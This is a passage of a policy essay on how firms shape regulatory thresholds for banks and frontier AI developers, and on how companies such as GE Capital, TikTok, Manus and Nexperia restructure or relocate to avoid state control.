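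In written testimony to the Senate in March 2015, Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), asked Congress to raise the threshold. SVB served technology start-ups and their investors, and had about $40 billion in assets at the time. Becker argued that banks like his posed no systemic risk and that SVB would otherwise have to divert money from lending to compliance. The news site The Lever later found that SVB had spent more than half a million dollars on federal lobbying between 2015 and 2018.

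Many others, including much larger regional banks, wanted the same change as SVB. Daniel Tarullo, the Fed governor then responsible for regulation, had suggested a threshold of $100 billion in 2014. In May 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion, by 67 votes to 31 in the Senate and 258 to 159 in the House. The law gave SVB what it had asked for, but it would probably have passed without SVB's testimony.

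Congress allowed the Fed to keep stricter rules for banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets, but the Fed made little use of that power. Under its October 2019 rule, most of these banks were exempt from the standard liquidity requirement and were stress-tested every two years instead of every year. SVB then grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021, by which time the Fed's rule mattered more to it than the statutory threshold did.

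SVB had put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023 and were waiting to withdraw another $100 billion the next morning, when regulators closed the bank. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation first estimated the cost to its insurance fund at $20 billion.

That April, the Fed published its *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank*, conducted under Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The review blamed SVB's managers first, and then supervisors who had been slow to see the bank's problems and force it to fix them. SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. The review also concluded that the 2019 rule and a less assertive style of supervision had made the examiners' job harder. SVB would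 have fallen about 9% short of the earlier liquidity requirement in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. Under the new rules, its first Fed stress test was not due until 2024.

Barr claimed only that stricter rules would probably have made the bank more resilient, not that they would have saved it. Randal Quarles, his predecessor, denied that the changes made during his own tenure had weakened supervision. Michelle Bowman, another governor, objected that the rest of the board had not reviewed the document before it came out. Even under stricter rules, SVB might have passed its stress test, because the Fed's harshest scenario for 2022 assumed falling interest rates and so ignored the bank's main risk. The liquidity requirement assumed that ordinary companies would withdraw at most 40% of their uninsured deposits over 30 days, but SVB's customers tried to take out more than 80% of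 all deposits in two days.

Barr's cautious version seems about right. A shortfall in December would have given supervisors a reason to make SVB raise cash three months before the run, though the bank might still have failed.

SVB's argument soon went out of date, which is the more troubling part of the case for AI. Becker described the risk posed by a bank with $40 billion in assets, and within seven years the bank was five times as large. The training compute of leading AI models has recently grown fivefold in little more than a year.

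### How the AI numbers changed

The compute figure in American proposals has hardly changed. President Biden's 2023 order used 10^26 operations, and each of the texts below uses the same number. Lawmakers have instead changed the financial conditions they attach to it.

| Text | Who faces the heavier duties, above 10^26 operations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, final version (2024) | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Vetoed |
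| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Developers that have spent over $100 million on training compute | Rewritten |
| California SB 53 (September 2025) | Over $500 million in annual revenue | In force |
| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Split into 11 bills |
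| FRONTIER Act, "large" tier (July 2026) | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over 36 months | Pending |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" tier | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, over 36 months | Pending |

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 originally used a threshold based on compute and performance. He added the $100 million condition after start-ups and open-source developers complained that the bill might cover them. In July 2024 Anthropic asked for further changes, including the removal of a proposed state agency. Wiener made several of them in August and credited the company. This is the clearest link between a request and a result in this history, but the changes mostly concerned developers' duties, not the threshold.

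OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He criticised its metric, arguing that a rule based on size and cost could miss smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous. Yet a year later he signed SB 53, which also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 53 left out SB 1047's general duty to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, so these duties were probably a bigger obstacle than the metric.

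The origin of SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold is less clear. In July 2025 Anthropic proposed covering companies with annual revenue of about $100 million, or about $1 billion in yearly research or capital spending. California set the revenue threshold five times as high and left out a spending test, and Anthropic endorsed the bill anyway.

In New York, technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul over the RAISE Act, and news reports in December 2025 described her first proposal for amending it as largely copied from SB 53. She signed the act that month on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the 2025 text and replaces it with a new article. A laboratory that spent heavily on training but sold little counted as large under the 2025 text but no longer does. Given this sequence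 of events, industry probably influenced the rewrite.

Illinois followed with SB 315. Writing for OpenAI in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) welcomed the three states' laws as a move towards a common baseline.

The federal draft of June 2026 combined the same two figures, $500 million and 10^26, according to Mondaq. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that lawyers at DLA Piper thought the draft's rules for frontier models drew on the three state laws. The revenue figure that California adopted in September 2025 thus reached a congressional draft nine months later. If lawmakers copy one another like this, a company gains most by lobbying the first to set a threshold.

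**From the draft to the FRONTIER Act.** The thresholds then rose for some duties and fell for others. Under the June draft, every company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have needed an audit by a licensed verifier every six months. The July bill requires a licensed verifier only in its top tier, which covers companies averaging about $1.7 billion in revenue and $3.3 billion in AI spending a year. But companies averaging only about $17 million in yearly revenue over three years must publish a safety plan and pay for a yearly audit if they spent at least $1 billion on AI in that period. A company with $200 million in yearly revenue and $2 billion in yearly AI spending would have escaped the draft's main duties. Under the bill, it would need a plan and an audit, though not a licensed verifier.

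The sponsors had invited comments from industry, researchers, workers and the public, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, so the new figures could have come from any of these groups. Anthropic's June 2026 proposals are the closest public parallel because they also included a threshold for AI spending. But they would have covered a company that passed either the revenue or the spending threshold, while the bill requires both. Amuse on X, an opinion newsletter, relays a September Washington Examiner report that OpenAI's lobbyists were backing provisions of the bill. The reported support came after the bill was introduced and does not explain where the figures came from.

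The "both" requirement leaves out laboratories with almost no sales, so it could help Safe Superintelligence. When the company was founded in 2024, it announced that it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence.

The bill also gives firms a reason to keep lobbying after it passes. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would review the thresholds at least every two years, but only to decide "whether an increase is warranted". The Under Secretary would have to take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. These advances let developers build an equally dangerous model with fewer operations, which would normally be a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the Under Secretary could not do so.

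### OpenAI's blueprint and Anthropic's framework

OpenAI and Anthropic have revenues far above $500 million, so only an enormous increase in the FRONTIER Act's dollar figures would exempt them. They have more to gain from shaping what happens to companies above the threshold. Both published detailed proposals in June 2026, eight days apart.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes requiring the most capable models to undergo a federal evaluation before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, would test the model and recommend safeguards, but it could not approve or block the release. The developer would decide whether to release the model and would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

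Anthropic (2026) argues in its *Advanced AI Framework* that there should ultimately be a way to "block or deter deployment" of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. The framework would cover developers that use more than 10^25 operations to train a model, a tenth of the usual American threshold, if they also have yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. An agency could bar a developer from releasing further models until the developer corrected a violation and, in extreme cases, could restrict models already in use.

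Anthropic offers these powers as options for policymakers to combine, and suggests that they could start with something lighter. It also proposes limits on the agency, which might have to go to court before imposing a remedy. The agency might also be barred from acting on its own view of a model's danger and restricted to listed violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding that the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe.

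State control can range from reporting requirements to ownership. OpenAI's plan goes as far as mandatory testing, and Anthropic's could go as far as blocking a model's release. Neither would let the government run a model. Anthropic's position may be self-interested, since its rivals would face the same rules, but it is hard to describe as lobbying for a weaker trigger.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an Institute for Security and Technology commentary that shares its title with OpenAI's blueprint, is the fullest independent critique of OpenAI's plan. Khan argues that an evaluator without the power to withhold permission is more like a well-funded team of government testers attached to a disclosure rule. The deadline makes this worse, because the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded. A missed deadline could instead trigger a limited extension.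 The June draft would have given CAISI about $100 million a year, but Khan expects a shortage of expert staff, whom AI companies can pay more. The design does avoid giving one government office the power of a censor, which Khan accepts as a legitimate aim.

OpenAI's blueprint never defines "severe risk", although its rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all use the idea. It also does not say which models count as the most capable. Khan compares this with a 2022 law that required companies to report serious cyber incidents. Four years later, officials still had not settled the definition of a reportable incident.

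Vagueness can work against a company, because officials can read an undefined term broadly. They can also act quickly without a published threshold, as they did when they restricted Fable 5 in June 2026. A firm benefits from vagueness mainly if it later helps to define the term. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers on ways of measuring recursive self-improvement, using measurements that the developers supply. Khan considers this the most durable source of influence in the plan, because whoever defines the benchmark also decides what counts as dangerous. A future statute could tie state control to CAISI's benchmark and leave the benchmark's content to a process in which the companies take part.

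The choice of evaluator also matters. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reports that the White House had put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating risks, while OpenAI wanted the civilian CAISI. CAISI already tests models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A company worried about state control might reasonably prefer a standards office to an intelligence agency, even if both ran the same tests.

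### Replacing state laws

Congress had rejected pre-emption twice before the June 2026 draft. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt to put pre-emption in the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Broadband Breakfast reported that the technology industry welcomed the order, but by June 2026 the effort had stalled in the courts.

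The draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build models, but states could still have regulated how people use them. Two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported it. The AFL-CIO, a trade-union federation, opposed the pre-emption, and the leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI refused to treat the draft as a basis for discussion.

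The FRONTIER Act narrowed federal pre-emption to state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, which is close to what Anthropic had asked for six weeks earlier. Anthropic wanted pre-emption limited to "the specific frontier governance functions Congress has expressly chosen to occupy". Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the bill as matching pre-emption to "the governance functions the Act occupies". Lawyers often speak of federal law "occupying" a field, but the phrases are similar enough to suggest that the drafters had read Anthropic's framework or spoken to someone who had.

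Anthropic, however, would accept pre-emption only if the federal law met or exceeded the strongest measures in its own framework. OpenAI also wants Congress to build on the state laws, and to pre-empt state rules on the same risks once a comprehensive federal system is in place. Khan worries about the timing, because Congress can cancel a state law on the day it passes a bill, while CAISI might need years to develop the tests that are supposed to replace it. During those years, developers would face fewer obligations than they do now, even if the final federal system were strict.

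### The case for listening to firms

Not every request for a higher or narrower threshold is an attempt to escape regulation. Much of the expertise needed to test frontier models is inside the companies that build them, as Khan acknowledges, and officials working alone make mistakes. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted only AI chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. A sound objection from an engineer might have improved that rule before Nvidia designed the A800. Some proposals for higher thresholds come from outside the regulated industry. Tarullo suggested one for banks while he was a Fed governor, and Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's compute threshold to 10^26 FLOP.

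A higher threshold can spare small developers a burden, because much of the cost of compliance is the same for a firm of any size. If an audit, a lawyer and the paperwork cost $5 million a year, they take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $5 billion and 10% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. Amuse on X adds that a small laboratory may have to wait months for one of the few qualified assessors. Large firms can therefore benefit from a threshold that is too low, because it burdens their competitors more than it burdens them. Khan says OpenAI's evaluations could be a tollbooth for start-ups trying to reach the frontier, depending on where Congress sets the threshold and who pays.

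The FRONTIER Act's spending condition addresses most of this concern. A company in the Act's "large" tier may have little revenue, but it has spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, so the same $5 million would be at most about 1.5% of its average yearly spending.

When a company proposes a limit, it is useful to check whether the company would fall outside it. SVB would have fallen outside the limit it proposed, and said so. Anthropic would remain covered by its own proposal, which makes its technical advice easier to trust on this point, though not necessarily on others. Khan recommends that CAISI consult the companies about the measurements, publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and make the final decision itself.

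### The 2026 elections and the rewritten bill

Companies and their investors also tried to influence who would write the rules, mainly through super PACs, political groups that can spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million. Its backers include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which wants stricter rules and has money from Anthropic's side, spent more than $63 million.

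Such spending is small compared with what owners might lose to state control. If they expected a law imposing state control to cost them $150 billion, a $54 million campaign would pay for itself by reducing the law's chance of passing by 0.04 percentage points.

The most expensive fight was over the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites an analysis of official records in Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), which puts the total at $21.3 million. Bores lost his primary in June even though the super PAC supporting him had outspent the one opposing him by nearly two to one, so money alone can hardly explain the result.

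The effort to win that race drew objections from many OpenAI employees, and Brockman withdrew from a planned second donation of $25 million. Only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to Sledge's analysis. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Such payments make it harder for outsiders to trace who asked for what.

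In November, 41 of the 48 candidates backed by Leading the Future were elected. Many of them ran in safe seats and had little record on AI, so the figure measures access more than influence. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. The two results probably reflect different sets of races. The largest bet was on Senator Darline Graham, whom the network and a closely linked group supported with $4 million to $5 million. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

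Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. Ten of the 17 candidates backed by Public First won, including Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good, which gives members of Congress a reason to fear voters more than super PACs.

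After the election, Trahan rewrote the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal rule. States could keep stricter laws, which would remove much of what the industry had hoped to gain from pre-emption. The timing suggests that the election caused the change. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House, so Trahan will no longer need Obernolte and other Republicans to pass a bill there.

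Opponents of the new version still have an easier task than its supporters, because a company that wants to stop a trigger for state control needs to block it at only one stage. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats 56 seats in the next Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to proceed, so at least four Republicans would have to support the bill. President Trump would then have to sign it, or two-thirds of each chamber would have to override his veto.

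## Restructuring the company or moving it abroad

A company that can't get a rule rewritten may still be able to change what the rule applies to. It can sell the part of its business that worries the government, or ring-fence that part by putting it in a separate legal entity, so that a claim on the rest of the group does not extend to it. It can also move the whole company to another country. How well these options work depends on which assets the state needs and how easily those assets can be moved.

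### The assets behind a frontier model

A state could block a model's release with an order to the company. But to run and improve the model, the state would need the weights, the code, enough chips and electricity, people who understand the system, and the legal rights to use it all. The table gives rough estimates of how quickly an American developer could move each of these.

| Asset | To another entity | To another country | Main legal obstacles |
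|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Days, by contract | Minutes to hours | Export controls, where the government applies them |
| Code and training methods | Days, by contract | Hours to copy, months for a new team to master | Export controls on technology; tax on transfers of intellectual property |
| Chips and data centres | Weeks to months, by sale or lease | Months to ship chips, one to three years to build a site | Export licences for advanced chips; building and power permits |
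| Staff | Days to weeks, if they agree | Months | Foreign visas; export rules that follow US citizens abroad |
| Patents, contracts and shares | Days to months | Days to months | Consent of partners and shareholders; tax; investment screening |

Model weights are by far the easiest part of an AI company to move. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second could send abroad in about 11 minutes. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In May 2025 the department announced that it would not enforce the rule.

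But copying a model abroad leaves the original within the state's reach. The company would also have to delete the version at home, and doing that after an order arrived would be an obvious violation of the order. Even if the state seizes one copy, it may not know whether others exist.

Many developers already rent their chips from cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Renting gives them little protection from state control, since a government can send its order to the cloud company instead.

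Staff can change employers quickly. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, within three days more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. Moving them to another country would have been much slower, and some legal duties would still have applied to them abroad. Since 2022, for example, US citizens, wherever they live, have needed a licence to help certain advanced Chinese chip factories.

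### GE Capital's way out of its designation

The Dodd-Frank Act put large banks under stricter supervision and let the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US financial regulators, place other financial companies under Federal Reserve supervision. In July 2013 the council designated GE Capital, General Electric's lending arm, as systemically important, meaning that its failure could threaten the financial system. GE Capital had roughly $540 billion in assets at the end of 2012 and relied heavily on short-term borrowing, which lenders can refuse to renew in a panic.

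In April 2015 GE announced that it would sell most of the business and expected the plan to cost about $16 billion in after-tax charges. It had already begun to separate Synchrony, its American store-card business. Over the next year it sold property assets to Blackstone and Wells Fargo, lending businesses to Wells Fargo, and its online bank deposits to Goldman Sachs. It also cut its short-term borrowing through commercial paper from about $43 billion to $5 billion.

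GE asked the council to withdraw the designation in March 2016, and the council did so in June. By then GE Capital's assets had fallen to about $265 billion. That was still more than five times the $50 billion that the council used as a first screen, so GE did not escape by slipping under a number. The council looked at what remained and judged it much safer. (MetLife, an insurer, fought the same kind of designation in court.)

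GE sold partly to avoid supervision, but its executives also argued that a large lender funded by the markets could no longer earn acceptable returns. A company that found the business more attractive might have kept it and accepted the Fed's supervision.

An AI developer would find GE's approach hard to copy. GE could sell its loans in pieces, and each piece was less dangerous outside the group than inside it. Many went to Wells Fargo, a bank that the Fed already supervised closely. A frontier model cannot be split up this way, so if a developer sold its most capable model, it would be just as dangerous in the buyer's hands, and a state-control trigger could apply to the buyer. The developer could leave frontier AI and keep its other products, which would be the kind of substantive change the government presumably wanted.

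### TikTok's American business

TikTok tried to avoid a forced sale by offering the US government some control over its American operations. Officials feared that China could use TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to collect data on Americans or influence which videos they saw. In 2022 TikTok set up a subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security, to handle American users' data, and began storing the data with the American company Oracle, which would also inspect the app's source code. TikTok said it spent more than $1.5 billion on the plan, known as Project Texas. A draft agreement would have let the government shut the app down in the United States if TikTok broke the terms.

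The government did not accept the offer. It later said in court that the source code ran to about two billion lines and that Oracle would need three years to review it. ByteDance's engineers in China would meanwhile have kept working on the recommendation algorithm, the system that chooses each user's videos. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance sold its American business. The law also barred any continued cooperation with ByteDance on the algorithm. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, and President Trump then postponed enforcement several times.

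A new joint venture took over TikTok's American business in January 2026. Oracle, the private-equity firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX each own 15%, and ByteDance kept 19.9%. Under the 2024 law, an app counts as foreign-controlled if owners from China or another listed country hold at least 20%. ByteDance's stake is a clear case of bunching just below that threshold.

Control of the algorithm remained in dispute because two governments had a claim on it. China had added recommendation technology to its list of restricted exports in August 2020, so ByteDance could not sell the algorithm without Beijing's permission. The joint venture instead licenses the algorithm, and says it will retrain it on American users' data under Oracle's supervision. The White House treats this as a full separation, but John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, has warned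 that a licence could leave ByteDance with influence.

Retraining changes what the algorithm has learned, but the venture still depends on its old parent if it needs ByteDance's engineers for each later version. Outsiders can't tell whether it does without the full terms of the licence. An AI developer that moved its weights into a separate company would face a similar question about dependence. The separate company could run the existing model, but it would soon fall behind unless the developer kept supplying new ones, and a regulator could reasonably treat a company that relied on the developer in this way as part of it.

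### OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI and Anthropic have both separated the power to choose directors from ownership of most shares. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft, but the foundation appoints all the directors and can remove them.

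Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it choose a majority of the board. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. A large enough majority of the ordinary shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

Both arrangements protect the company's mission from investors who might prefer faster profits and from a buyer who wants control. They would therefore also hinder a government that tried to gain control by buying shares. If the US government owned 51% of OpenAI's business, for example, the foundation would still choose the board.

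A government order binds a company regardless of who appointed its directors. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would apply to a developer controlled by a charitable foundation as they would to any other. A government could also take a model's weights without replacing the board. OpenAI's structure may give public officials more influence, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities in their states. Both negotiated conditions before allowing the company's 2025 restructuring.

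The foundation and the trust could still affect how each company responded to an order. Their directors might go to court where ordinary directors would settle, or cooperate because they agreed with the government about the danger. Neither structure obliges them to resist.

### Manus's move to Singapore

Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as market research with little supervision. Its Chinese parent, Butterfly Effect, moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore after the American investor Benchmark led a funding round, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. Manus also cut most of its staff in China and stopped offering services there, as the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports in *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*. Founders hoped such moves would keep both Beijing and Washington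 from interfering, a strategy that *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus* (Small, 2026) calls "Singapore-washing".

Beijing let the move happen but intervened after Meta announced on 29 December 2025 that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion. In January, Chinese regulators began a review of the deal that covered export controls and technology transfer. In March they stopped two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China. On 27 April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main economic planning agency, prohibited the foreign investment and ordered the parties to cancel the sale, which they had already completed.

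Meta undid the deal, although a person briefed on the decision had told the Financial Times that the order was mainly a warning to others, because a finished deal is hard to undo. By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to phase the product out, as Stan (2026) reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*. Earlier shareholders, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, bought Manus back for $2 billion, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). Manus resumed independent operations on 1 September, about four months after the order.

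Manus has done fairly well as a business since Meta's acquisition of it was unwound. It raised more than $500 million in October, according to Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars* (2026), an AFP report. Press reports put its value at $4 billion, twice Meta's price. It is still based in Singapore, and both co-founders appeared at an event there in September. It has begun hiring a team to build products for China, the market it had left, according to Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound*.

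Moving its headquarters to Singapore gave Manus less protection than its founders presumably hoped, because Beijing could still act against two of them personally. Singapore did not take up the dispute. Caixin reported that its government said no local law had been broken and that it respected other countries' security concerns.

The sale of Manus seems to have provoked Beijing more than its move to Singapore did. Chinese officials called the acquisition a "conspiratorial" attempt to hollow out the country's technology base, and the earlier move made that accusation easier to believe. If Manus had stayed independent in Singapore, Beijing might well have left it alone.

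### Nexperia and the transfers to China

Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. Its factories in Germany and Britain produce silicon wafers, and its plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines cut the wafers into chips and package them. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, has been on the US Entity List since December 2024 (Baker McKenzie, *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese-owned Nexperia*, 2025). Exporters need a licence to supply American technology to companies on that list.

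In late 2023, Nexperia's management asked the Dutch economics ministry for help in gaining recognition as a Dutch company. *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that Zhang Xuezheng, who founded Wingtech and ran Nexperia, resisted the necessary changes. On 29 September 2025, the United States extended its Entity List restrictions to foreign companies at least 50% owned by listed companies (Cleary Gottlieb, *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists*, 2025). The extension covered Nexperia.

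The next day the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act. The government had not used this emergency law since 1952, according to its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (Government of the Netherlands, 2025). His order let him block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia or Europe's chip supply. It would last for up to a year, according to his 14 October letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, 2025). The Act has no numerical threshold and sets so few criteria that the minister appears to have wide discretion, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) observed.

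Karremans acted because of transfers out of the company. In the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' second *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), dated 19 November, he wrote that Zhang had been moving equipment, money and intellectual property to a foreign company that Zhang controlled outside the Nexperia group, and that Zhang planned to close or sharply shrink Nexperia's European sites once enough had moved. Bloomberg's *Nexperia Ex-CEO Plan to Move Machines Spurred Dutch Seizure* (2025) cites people close to the situation as saying that Zhang meant to ship machines from Germany and Britain and move patents to China. Wingtech and Zhang have denied the allegations in a later damages suit over the split.

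Some of Nexperia's directors went to court on 1 October. The Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which handles company disputes, suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with a casting vote, and placed all but one of the shares under an administrator. Wingtech still owns the shares but has lost the voting rights. Together, the minister's order and the court's measures removed Wingtech's control of Nexperia within days, although the minister wrote that his order was "not a takeover" and the court considered only the company's interests.

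**How far the transfers were an attempt to avoid control.** The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, published in February 2026, refers to indications that Zhang changed the company's strategy "under the threat of upcoming sanctions" without consulting colleagues. The court also found signs that he had stopped keeping to agreements with the ministry. This is consistent with an American restriction pushing him to move assets towards China, which then led the Dutch state to intervene. But the judges were also concerned about a conflict of interest, and the transfers may have served Zhang's own companies more than they protected Nexperia from any government.

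Court records show that in June 2025 US officials told the Dutch that Nexperia would almost certainly need a new chief executive to gain an exemption from the American restrictions. Karremans says he took no instructions from any country, but given the timing, the American rule probably had some influence on him. Even without it, a plan to move Europe's capacity out of reach would have alarmed most ministers.

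NL Times' *Economic Affairs Min. stands by controversial Nexperia intervention despite fallout* reports that Karremans decided not to warn foreign governments before he intervened, partly to keep Nexperia's owner, Wingtech, from finding out and responding quickly. A letter described in NL Times' *New evidence* shows that he feared that Nexperia might ignore his order and that crucial processes would be lost once they left Europe.

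Some of this happened in China anyway. Managers there told staff to disregard outside directives, according to NL Times' *Chinese Nexperia managers order staff to ignore Dutch oversight*. On 4 October Beijing restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites, and the resulting shortage stopped production at some of the company's customers. On 19 November 2025, when exports were resuming, Karremans suspended his order except for a duty to report transfers of equipment and knowledge. The court's measures stayed in place.

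A year later Nexperia was still split. In August 2026 a court in Dongguan froze the company's stakes in its Chinese subsidiaries for three years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026). Wingtech's revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than 90% lower than a year earlier, and its auditor could not verify 57% of its assets.

On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's search for a long-term solution. Wingtech could be fined up to €300 million if it disobeys, according to its own filing, cited in Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). The court-appointed officials can now ask investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake. Wingtech says the officials proposed that it keep the Chinese business and accept a minority stake in the rest, which it calls expropriation.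 The officials deny trying to expropriate it. Nexperia's interim chief executive said Wingtech should receive fair compensation in any sale, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *安世半导体CEO：仍有可能与中国业务重新整合* (2026).

### When moving is worth the risk

A simple calculation shows why an attempt to leave can make the owners worse off. Suppose that, if the company stays, there is a probability q of a takeover that costs the owners a share h of its value. Moving costs them a share k. While the company is moving, there is a probability d that the state notices and takes control, with the same loss h. If a completed move removed all risk of a takeover, the owners would gain by moving only when:

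k + d × h < q × h, or d < q − k / h

If the chance of a takeover is 50%, the loss from a takeover is 60% and moving costs 10%, the owners gain by moving only if d is below about 33%. If the chance of a takeover were only 10%, the limit would be negative, and the owners would lose by moving even if nobody noticed.

A frontier developer would have trouble keeping d low. It could copy its weights abroad in minutes, but it would also need a data centre, export licences for the chips and hundreds of employees willing to emigrate. Arranging these would give officials months or years to notice. The numbers also hold only if the new host leaves the company alone. A small country might offer good terms and then give in to pressure from a large one, or decide it wanted control itself.

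The best time to move is therefore early, while the company is small and governments have little interest in it. Manus got the timing right. Some owners also hold their shares through a company in a country with a suitable investment treaty, which may let them claim compensation without moving the business.

### How governments close these exits

**Counting affiliates together** makes dividing a company on paper less useful. The American 50% rule did this for the Entity List, and the FRONTIER Act would add up affiliates' revenue and spending for its size tiers. But the 50% rule treated Nexperia as an extension of Wingtech while some of Nexperia's managers were seeking more independence from Wingtech. An owner could also escape the rule by cutting its stake to 49%. Caixin Global's *US formally suspends sweeping export control rule for one year* (2025) reports that the United States suspended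 the rule after about six weeks, following trade talks with China.

Export controls on technology apply before a transfer takes place. China's control on recommendation algorithms gave it a veto over TikTok's sale, although the buyers and most of the users were outside China. The United States has similar leverage over a developer that leaves, because the developer would still need American chips. A control on model weights would be harder to enforce than one on chips, because chips shipped abroad have to pass through customs, while an engineer with the right permissions could send a model abroad before anyone had applied for a licence.

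Investment screening lets a government review purchases by foreign buyers, but a company that relocates under the same owners may have no transaction to review. Beijing's order against Manus followed such a review, but there was no comparable review when the company moved to Singapore. The Dutch screening law has a different gap, since it covers purchases only as far back as September 2020. Wingtech had taken control of Nexperia in 2019, which helps explain why the minister used a law from 1952 instead.

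A government can also reverse a transfer that has already happened. American bankruptcy law offers a model, since it lets a trustee recover assets that a debtor moved within the previous two years to keep them from creditors. China reversed Meta's purchase of Manus without any such time limit. Reversal works best for shares and contracts, which a buyer can hand back. Meta returned the company, but it had already built Manus's technology into some of its own products, and its engineers had worked with the technology for months. If a developer had sent its model weights abroad, the recipient could return the shares, but officials would have no reliable way to check that it had deleted every copy of the weights.

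## What multinationals did to deter expropriation

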